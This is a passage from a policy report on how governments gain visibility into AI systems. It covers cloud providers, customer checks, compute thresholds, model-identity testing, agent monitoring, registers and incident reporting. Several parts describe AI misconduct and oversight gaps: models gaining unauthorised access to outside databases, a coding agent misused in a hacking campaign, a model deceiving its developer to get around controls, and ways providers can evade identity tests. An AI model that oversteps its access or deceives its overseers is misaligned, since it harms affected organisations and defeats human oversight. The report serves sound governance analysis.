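An authority also needs legal power over whoever holds the records. A government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre that is on its territory or run by a company with headquarters there. The two claims often belong to different governments. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how often US companies run data centres abroad.

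Researchers searched for data centre projects in 193 countries during 2024, using an AI search tool and then ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. After reviewing all the data by hand, they listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Since few projects disclose their number of chips, the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

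| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic companies (neither US nor Chinese) | 10% | 11% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

Companies from other foreign countries ran most of the remaining projects, but these were worth very little. Among projects said to involve AI, the US share of value was higher, at 56 per cent.

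The 48 per cent figure is best read as a minimum for this sample. If US companies ran all the projects with no identified operator, their share would be 84 per cent. The sample may not resemble the world's data centres, since it contains only projects that someone had made public. Some governments deliberately under-report, so Richardson and colleagues think they have probably underestimated Chinese companies' share. The standard search question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured projects that governments were keen to advertise. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building, and some of the planned projects may never open.

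Even so, the study suggests that having computing power built at home does not give a government exclusive control of it. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Whether a company obeys depends on enforcement and on agreements between the governments involved.

### The roles of a cloud company

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use compute providers, the companies that make computing power available for AI, as intermediaries. They give them four roles:

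- *Securers* protect models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- *Record keepers* store high-level information on who uses how much computing power.
- *Verifiers* check customers' identities and some of their activities.
- *Enforcers* limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Airlines already do something similar. The law requires them to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. Record keeping and verification matter most to an authority that wants visibility. Heim and colleagues rightly treat reporting to the government as a separate step, because a cloud company can keep excellent records that no regulator receives.

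The proposal involves a conflict of interest, because some of the largest compute providers develop frontier models themselves and others have close partnerships with developers. Heim and colleagues want the duties to also cover a company's use of its own machines, so that it cannot avoid them by having no customer. But a company that keeps records on itself is in effect making a declaration, and an authority would need some outside way to check it.

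A cloud company can see who holds an account, how they pay, which data centres they use, and how many chips they rent for how long. It can also infer roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. It does not normally see the model or the constraints, although it will know the model if it sells access to it. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025) mentions one such service, Amazon's Bedrock, which offers Anthropic's models among others.

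Cloud companies also cannot see who operates a system when the operator is not the account holder. In the hospital's case, the hospital pays the software firm, the software firm pays the developer, and the developer rents the machines. The cloud company's bill names only the developer, so a health regulator could not use cloud bills to find hospitals that use the assistant this way.

### How a customer check works

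Know-your-customer rules require a provider to establish a customer's real identity before or during service. Suppose a company in Singapore asks a Malaysian data centre for 400 B200 chips. The data centre collects the company's name, address, registration number and means of payment, and checks them against a public register and documents from the company. It then traces the company's ownership up to the ultimate parent, so if a Cayman Islands company owns the Singaporean one, the data centre has to ask who owns the Cayman company. It also checks the names it finds against government lists of restricted companies and people.

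The check continues after the account opens. Administrators who always log in from Shenzhen, or payments from an unrelated company, may show that the customer's first answers were false or that the account has changed hands. Some owners are hard to trace because company registers do not always list them. A data centre may also identify a reseller correctly but know nothing about the people who use the chips. Checking every cloud customer would be expensive and intrusive. Heim and colleagues would concentrate on those who use enough computing power to build frontier models, which would leave out almost all hospitals.

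The 2023 executive order told the US Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order before binding rules were in place, which left the gap that CNAS complained of.

In 2009 BIS advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Chinese rentals described earlier were therefore legal.

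The November rule now requires data centres outside the United States, and the exporters who supply them, to check their customers, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Malaysian data centre would need a licence if the ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, because 400 chips exceed the threshold of about 330. The same applies if the data centre bought the chips for another purpose and took on the Chinese customer later. It can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoids the facts.

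The rule has gaps. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 300 chips from each of five unconnected data centres, 1,500 in total, and stay below the threshold. Inside the United States, cloud companies must not deal with people under sanctions, but they still have no general duty to find out who their customers are.

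### What a bill reveals about training

A cloud company can estimate how much computation a customer has used without reading any of the customer's data. The calculation is simple:

computation ≈ chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The bill shows the number and type of chips and how long they were used, and the chip's specifications give its speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the work achieves. INF Tech's 2,300 chips can each perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Training for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

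The 40 per cent utilisation is an assumption, but an authority could calculate an upper limit from the bill without it. At full utilisation, the chips would have performed 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 8 × 10²⁵ if the company trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. The authority could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations from the bill alone. It could not confirm that a large run had taken place without data on how busy the chips were, because a customer may rent chips and leave them idle. Cloud companies can also collect that data.

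The same kind of data helps distinguish training from inference. Conventional training keeps a large group of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Running an assistant for doctors uses many smaller groups of chips that answer separate requests, and demand rises in the morning and falls at night. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably develop reliable ways to classify such work. But the distinction has become less clear because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Much of that work looks like inference from outside.

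Bills don't show what data a model learned from or whether its developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues say that verifying either would currently require access to the customer's code and data. They hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. An authority also has to add up a customer's bills from different providers, which it can do only if the providers' customer checks link those bills to the same company.

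### Computation thresholds and the models below them

Laws use training computation to identify models that deserve special attention. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as the revoked executive order did. The training run in the example above would use a sixth of that, but it would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

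A computation threshold is useful because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model, and cloud companies can help check it. But it can miss capable models, because a developer with better algorithms than its rivals can match their models with less computation.

How many models a threshold misses also depends on how the law counts computing power. California's law adds the original training run to later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a new model built on an older one can cross the threshold even if the latest round of training was small. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a "frontier developer", even if most of its models are below it. If the company's yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. For a model below the threshold, California would lose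 the separate report that the law requires when a developer releases a new frontier model.

The EU is likely to miss fewer models. Its threshold is ten times lower, its count includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. But if algorithms keep improving, developers will need less computation each year to reach a given capability, and any fixed threshold will miss models that it would once have caught.

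On the same assumptions, INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips, which Tan judged far too few to train a frontier model, would take about 18 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Tencent's 15,000 rented chips would take under three months if they are equally fast. A whole project would take longer, because a developer also needs computing power for experiments and failed runs. A frontier model may also need more than 10²⁶ operations.

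The November export rule sets its threshold on the capacity a customer can use, which avoids the problem of counting operations. A data centre can work out this capacity from its own inventory, whatever the customer trains and however efficient the algorithms are. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer exactly at the threshold could perform a little under 10²⁵ operations in a year. But an online retailer can need as many chips as an AI developer, so the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products. To rely on that exemption, the data centre has to find out what the customer is doing with the chips, which its bills do not show.

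## Identifying the model, the agent and the user

A developer that serves its own model over the internet sees much more than a cloud company can learn from its bills, because every request passes through the developer's software. The developer has the customer's account and payment details, the text of each prompt and answer, and a record of which model version produced each answer. If the model can use tools, such as a web search or a booking system, the developer also sees when it uses them. These records can cover all five facts about a system, although someone has to infer the purpose from the prompts.

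An authority could learn a lot from such records without reading any prompts. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request. Companies that host models could report the volume of requests by industry and region, and companies that build applications could report what people use those applications for, such as therapy or screening job applicants. A health regulator could then learn, without seeing any patient's name, that hospitals send a million requests a month. The companies may object that the figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

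The account is the least reliable part of the record. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They could use these exchanges to train their own models. Anthropic had the text of the exchanges, but it had to work out who was behind the accounts from technical traces such as IP addresses.

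### Resale, deletion and private networks

In the hospital's case, the developer's customer is the software firm, which sends it patient records to summarise. The developer can't tell which doctor, or even which hospital, made the request unless the text reveals it. Some chains are longer. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral, a French developer whose model Microsoft hosts on its own cloud. Microsoft then receives and processes the usage data, and the businesses that build on the model often expect Microsoft to respect their privacy. A regulator would have to question both the software firm, which knows which hospital is involved, and the host, which has the text.

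Business customers can also ask a provider not to keep their prompts and answers. Chan and colleagues found that cloud companies were already offering such terms for language models in 2023, usually on condition that software could still scan the traffic for abuse. Under Google's terms, logs were kept for 72 hours, so an investigator who arrived a week later would find account and billing records but not the prompts and answers.

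This limit affected a 2025 court order in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, but OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with a no-retention agreement, because it had never stored their conversations.

The developer sees even less when the model runs inside the customer's own secure network. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made unusually detailed evidence about this public.

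### Claude at the Department of Defense

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

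After Anthropic sued, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) stated that the company could not view the department's prompts or directly observe how it used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not access the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, adds that the company could influence how the model worked for the department only before deployment.

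Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the department had justified the designation partly by claiming that the company might have a back door into its systems. But the government had strong reason to contradict Anthropic's evidence, and the court found that it had not. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyers relied on a different argument at a hearing in July. They said that an AI model is a "black box", unlike a rifle, which a buyer can take apart, so Anthropic could train hidden restrictions into a future version. That argument is about what a developer can do to a model before delivery, and it does not address the evidence about what Anthropic could see afterwards.

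Anthropic's information came from people. Its government customers gave it feedback, and the department could send it requests after testing a new model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Such feedback is a poor way to discover forbidden uses, because users have no reason to complain when a model complies.

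An Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task or that the task was right, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The government still cited the question as a reason for distrust. At the hearing, its lawyer argued that company executives should not question how the military used their technology.

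In August 2026 the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, explains that the majority did not think the statute required hostile intent. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

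Anthropic couldn't see how the department used its model because of how the department received it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Trump's order, describes a different arrangement, in which OpenAI serves its models to the department only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which include the two that Anthropic insisted on. This is OpenAI's account of its own contract, and it doesn't specify whether those staff can read individual prompts. But if the filters work as described, OpenAI could detect a forbidden use that Anthropic would have had to hear about from someone else.

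Anthropic had no usage records, so an outside body such as a congressional committee would have to ask the department or its contractors whether the department had respected Anthropic's two limits.

### Following an agent from one company to the next

Suppose the software firm lets its assistant order blood tests and book beds. The assistant is now an agent, and its actions leave traces at the laboratory and in the booking system as well as at the firm. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for tracking such agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Under their proposal, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, here the software firm, would do most of the work.

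An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's output. It could be a few lines of data at the start of an order to the laboratory, or a watermark on an image. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies one agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The laboratory would see the label, while the firm would hold the information that links it to the hospital. If a regulator noticed a series of strange orders, it could take the identifier to the firm and ask whose agent had placed them.

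Companies have since built parts of this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, gives each agent a public "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to connect to it. The card resembles the one Chan and colleagues had in mind, but it is mainly meant to help agents work together, and an authority would also want to know who is responsible for the agent. Since July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has cryptographically signed its requests to websites, so a website can check that they come from OpenAI, but the signature doesn't reveal which user sent the agent.

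An agent can also avoid identification by using a website as a person would. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that the shopping agent in its Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome user. Chan and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested that banks and other services could turn away agents without an identifier. That would give developers a strong reason to adopt identifiers, but only if the services can tell agents from people.

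*Real-time monitoring* means that software checks an agent's activity as it happens and can flag or stop it. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a spending limit. The firm could hold any order for more than 50 blood tests until a doctor confirmed it, much as banks suspend unusual payments. Monitoring doesn't require the firm to store what the agent did, so the only lasting record may be a list of flags. It can also miss harms that involve many agents. If several companies' agents collude on prices, each company sees only its own agent behaving normally.

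This is the measure that developers have taken furthest. According to the California court, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had falsely claimed in their prompts that they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities, who had depended on the company to notice the attack.

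*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs so that someone can reconstruct events later. The firm's log would show why the agent ordered a test, and the laboratory's would show what happened to the order. An investigator may need both, as well as the logs of any other agents that the first one started. Investigating harms that emerge slowly requires old logs. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias might become apparent only after years and across many companies. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that would be too short for such a case.

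Logs about an agent often contain information about its user, so Chan and colleagues want to limit what outsiders see. An authority could receive totals, individual records without names or, if it shows a compelling need, records with names. US regulators of futures markets already collect names only for traders above a certain size. In the New York Times case, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over individual records without names, in the form of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

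### Testing which model a service runs

Logs and identifiers come from the companies under scrutiny, but an outsider can check one of the five facts, the model, without their help. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model the service claims to run. A language model's output is normally partly random, so even identical copies give different answers, and the tester has to compare the two distributions of answers.

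Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) worked out how to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. Their best test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts with a score for how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character, and then calculates:

discrepancy = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

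Suppose two answers from the same source match at 60 per cent of positions on average, but an answer from the service and one from the reference match at only 45 per cent. The discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30. If the models were identical, it would be about zero. To judge whether 0.30 could be chance, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the discrepancy, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produce a discrepancy as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ. A service that does run the reference model then has a 5 per cent chance of failing.

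With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money, adding a watermark and training it further. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had used the published weights, one or two would have been expected to fail by chance. Compression is common and a customer may not mind it, so the mismatches don't prove that the 11 companies were cheating, but a hospital that had tested the original model would be using a slightly different one.

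In the hospital example, if the firm silently falls back to the cheaper model on three nights a month, a test on one random night has only a one in ten chance of coinciding with a switch. Testing every night, with the same error rates, would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three switches, but would also produce one or two false alarms a month on the other 27 nights. A regulator could use the alarms to decide which logs to request, but shouldn't fine anyone based on a single alarm.

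The regulator would also need a reference copy of the model. A copy of Llama is easy to get because anyone can download it. For a closed model, the regulator has to buy access from the developer and trust that the developer serves the same version to everyone. The firm's instructions to the model also change its answers, so the reference copy needs the same instructions, which the firm may regard as a trade secret.

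Later methods cost less or serve a slightly different purpose. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. The test needs only one word-fragment of output per request, costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training. It is designed to detect changes in a service over time, and it can't be used on the many services that don't report these probabilities. LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, is instead designed to identify which model from a known list a service is using. With eight questions, it correctly identified 42 versions more than 95 per cent of the time.

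A provider that expects a test can try to beat it. Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone do poorly if the provider uses a lightly compressed model or swaps the model for only some requests. If the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, its output distribution differs from the advertised model's by a tenth as much as if it swapped every request. The tester then needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the difference. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the advertised model, so Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that uses ordinary-looking questions.

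### Chinese models inside American products

Open-weight models are the largest gap here, because the developer has no account, payment or prompts to look at. If a company runs such a model on rented machines, the cloud provider could still notice a large deployment, and Chan and colleagues suggest the provider could then ask for proof that the customer keeps logs.

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was "hard to track". They had examined three companies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

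IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The company estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

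Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a regulator looking for Chinese AI in payment records or contracts would have found nothing. Because the models ran in the United States, user data did not have to go to China. The committees accepted that this substantially reduced the risk, but it also means that monitoring traffic to China would not have revealed the models.

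The committees found out mostly by asking. They began in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026), and all three companies later briefed them (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees knew to ask Airbnb and Anysphere because both companies' use of Chinese models was already public, so this approach would not find companies that keep their use quiet. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. In March 2026 a Cursor user noticed the name of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the technical identifier of a model that Anysphere had presented as its own, and Anysphere confirmed that it had built on Kimi.

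The three cases can't show how common such use is, because the committees did not choose them at random. Even DoorDash's own count leaves out any model that cost less than $5,000 to run. The report's recommendations include a chapter called "Know What Is Running", which implies that the government lacks this information.

A model identity test would be of limited help here. Anyone can download Qwen as a reference, but Airbnb has customised its versions, so their answers would differ from the original's. The test would correctly show that the models are not the same, but not whether one was derived from the other. A tool like LLMmap might detect that the models are related, but a company can train a model further until its typical responses change. Outsiders also cannot query many internal systems, such as DoorDash's inventory software.

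### Counting exposed servers

Another way to look for open-weight models is to scan the internet for machines that run them. Ollama, a popular free program for running these models, accepts requests only from the computer it is on unless the owner changes the settings. If the owner opens it to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can list the installed models and use them.

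In January 2026 SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, reported finding about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. This is the total for the whole period, so fewer were online at any one time, and a machine whose internet address changed may be counted more than once. Scanners can also mistake decoys, which security researchers set up to attract attackers, for real servers.

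The count is far more likely to understate open-weight use than to overstate it. It covers only one program, and large companies tend to use others. It also leaves out every machine behind a firewall or a password, where competent organisations keep their models. Neither Airbnb nor the European university hospital that opened its Qwen assistant to all staff should appear in such a scan.

A scan shows the approximate location of each machine it finds and the names of its installed models, though the owner can change those names. Identifying the operator is harder, because an internet address often leads only to a telephone or cable company, which knows the subscriber's name but usually won't disclose it without a legal order. The scan also can't show what people use the models for.

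## Registers, filings and incident reports

When scans don't reveal enough, an authority can require organisations to submit their own records of which AI systems they use or sell, and for what purpose.

A *register* is a list of AI systems or their operators, filled in by those who must declare them. How much an authority learns from a register depends on who must declare, what each entry contains, who can read it, who checks it, and how much actual use the register covers. The same factors apply to incident reports, although these describe events instead of systems.

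| Scheme | Who declares | Who can read it | Entries or start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | Everyone, except for police, migration and border systems | Opens in the second half of 2027 |
| China's filings | Providers of AI services that could sway the public | Everyone for the list, officials for the assessments | 611 services and 306 applications (November 2025) |
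| US federal inventory | Civilian agencies | Everyone, with exceptions | More than 1,700 uses (December 2024) |
| California incident reports | Frontier developers | State officials | First yearly summary due from January 2027 |
| New York incident reports | Large frontier developers | State officials | Duty starts 1 January 2027 |

The totals aren't comparable, because the Chinese figures count products and the American one counts uses.

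### The EU database

The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), part of the AI Act, requires a provider to enter a high-risk system in an EU-wide database before selling it or putting it into service. The duty applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions and decisions on public benefits. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page confirms that only Annex III systems go into the database, which leaves out high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Safety systems for water, electricity and road traffic go into national databases instead of the EU-wide one.

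An entry gives the provider's name, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the form by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the items that entries for police and migration systems may omit. The form has no field for the underlying general-purpose model or the data centre, so even a complete entry for the hospital's assistant could leave out two of the five facts.

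The register often omits the operator too, because only public bodies have to register as deployers. If a private hospital buys a registered system for sorting emergency patients, the authority can see that the system is on sale but not that the hospital uses it. The European Commission nonetheless promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* page. A Commission staff paper from November 2025 gives an estimate that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications are high-risk, but the estimate dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and doesn't measure how much people use each application.

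The invented hospital's assistant would probably not appear in the register, because the firm sells it for summarising records, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Emergency triage is on the list. If doctors began using the assistant to rank emergency patients, the hospital could itself become the provider of a high-risk system and have to register it, but it would first have to notice that doctors were using the assistant this way.

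Providers write their own database entries. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, the Commission runs the database and offers technical support but has no duty to check that entries are true. National authorities are mainly responsible for checking them, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. The Commission's AI Office can also demand information from developers of general-purpose models.

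In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The regulation did not move the duty to register, which is in a different part of the AI Act. Henning (2026) pointed out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that companies may therefore have had to register since 2 August 2026, in a database that the Commission will open only in the second half of 2027. A company could answer that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules defining a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 either.

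A prototype is already online. In August 2026 the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, and its *Deployments* page listed 22 uses of them. These entries are probably all test data, since one provider is called "High Risk Test CY" and one deployer "six-seven".

The database will still have a gap for older products after 2027. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Before the delay was adopted, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that it would reward companies for releasing risky systems early. Most AI products change often, which should narrow the gap over time, but the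 provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

### China's filings

China's filing system has been running for longer, and officials examine much of what companies file. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's assessment of the risks.

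Since August 2023, public generative AI services with the same potential have also needed a security assessment. A national standard specifies the tests. For example, the company must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. Provincial officials run their own tests before the filing goes to Beijing. In practice, a company must complete this process before it can launch a public chatbot, so the process works as a licence as well as a register.

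The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes each service's name, company, province and filing number. A company that builds an application on another company's filed model goes through a lighter local registration and must show users the model's name and filing number. The EU's form doesn't include which model an application is built on. Cursor's users discovered by chance that it was built on Kimi, but a Chinese application would have had to display the model's name.

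The CAC is mainly concerned with what the public sees, so its list covers the generative AI services that companies offer to the public. The rules exempt organisations that use the technology internally, so a Chinese hospital that runs Qwen only for its own doctors does not have to file anything under them. The list also doesn't show how many people use each service.

### Inventories of governments' own systems

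A government should find it easiest to get declarations from its own agencies, because it can order them to report. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. The combined inventory for 2024 was more than twice as long as the one for 2023. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part, so the public inventory would not have revealed the Defense Department's use of Claude.

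New York City's yearly report listed a record number of algorithmic tools in March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, so the agencies may have acquired more tools or declared more of those they already had. At the state level, New York's comptroller examined four agencies in an audit released in April 2025 and found "no inventory", although they were using AI to monitor prisoners and detect licence fraud, as BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reported.

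Even a complete inventory may be of little use to the people the systems affect. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released a roadmap in July 2026, and analysed 49 governance documents from 19 states. Duties that make North Carolina's AI systems visible to the state were already in force, but AI-specific ways to challenge or correct a decision were still advisory. One state framework directs agencies to notify people AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right.

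Gaikwad and colleagues call this pattern "visibility-first governance". They see something similar in federal policy. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people about AI and let them opt out, and its 2025 replacement dropped both duties but kept the inventories. They also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that an inventory and a public roadmap may win people's trust before any binding protection exists. It remains a hypothesis because the roadmap schedules the missing protections for 2026 and 2027. Their evidence covers what the rules require, so it doesn't show how complete the inventories are.

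The missing rights could also make the inventories less complete. A woman who learns that software scored her benefits claim can complain, and her complaint may expose a system that the agency never listed. If nobody has to tell her, the state loses one of the few outside checks on its records.

### Incident reports from frontier developers

California's SB 53, the 2025 law with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, has applied since January 2026. Besides the published frameworks and model reports described earlier, it requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they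 use internally, so the state learns something about models that are not yet on sale.

A report has to give the date, a plain description, the reasons why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
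- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition is narrow, and a hacking campaign like the one Anthropic reported in November 2025 would probably not trigger a report today. As far as is publicly known, that campaign hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Although the attackers deceived the model, the model did not deceive Anthropic.

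New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois has a similar framework that also requires developers to undergo audits.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be the wrong ones, but waiting for evidence leaves people exposed. The law therefore relies on developers, who have much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify what they disclose. Incident reports are part of that evidence. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents and decide how to sort it. They cite models that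 exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases as examples of risks that are no longer hypothetical. Under the four definitions, a developer could discover such a break-in without having to report it.

A good report can still tell officials a lot about a single failure, such as how it began, which safeguard missed it, and whether other developers should check for the same fault. It is much harder to learn from a pile of reports how often failures happen, because:

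reports filed = incidents × share noticed × share judged reportable × share of those filed

Suppose one developer has 10 reportable incidents, notices six and reports all six. A second has 40, notices two and reports both. The more dangerous company then looks safer to the state. To avoid that mistake, officials would need to know how hard each company looks for incidents. They would also need some information from people outside the companies, and California lets members of the public submit reports.

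Companies may also fail to report because they don't understand the rules. The Commission's staff paper lists complex requirements and limited awareness among the perceived reasons European companies under-report cyber incidents. A simpler form could then increase reporting even if companies became no more honest. It would not help with open-weight models, because their developers may never learn of incidents on other people's machines.

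### What New York City's employers published

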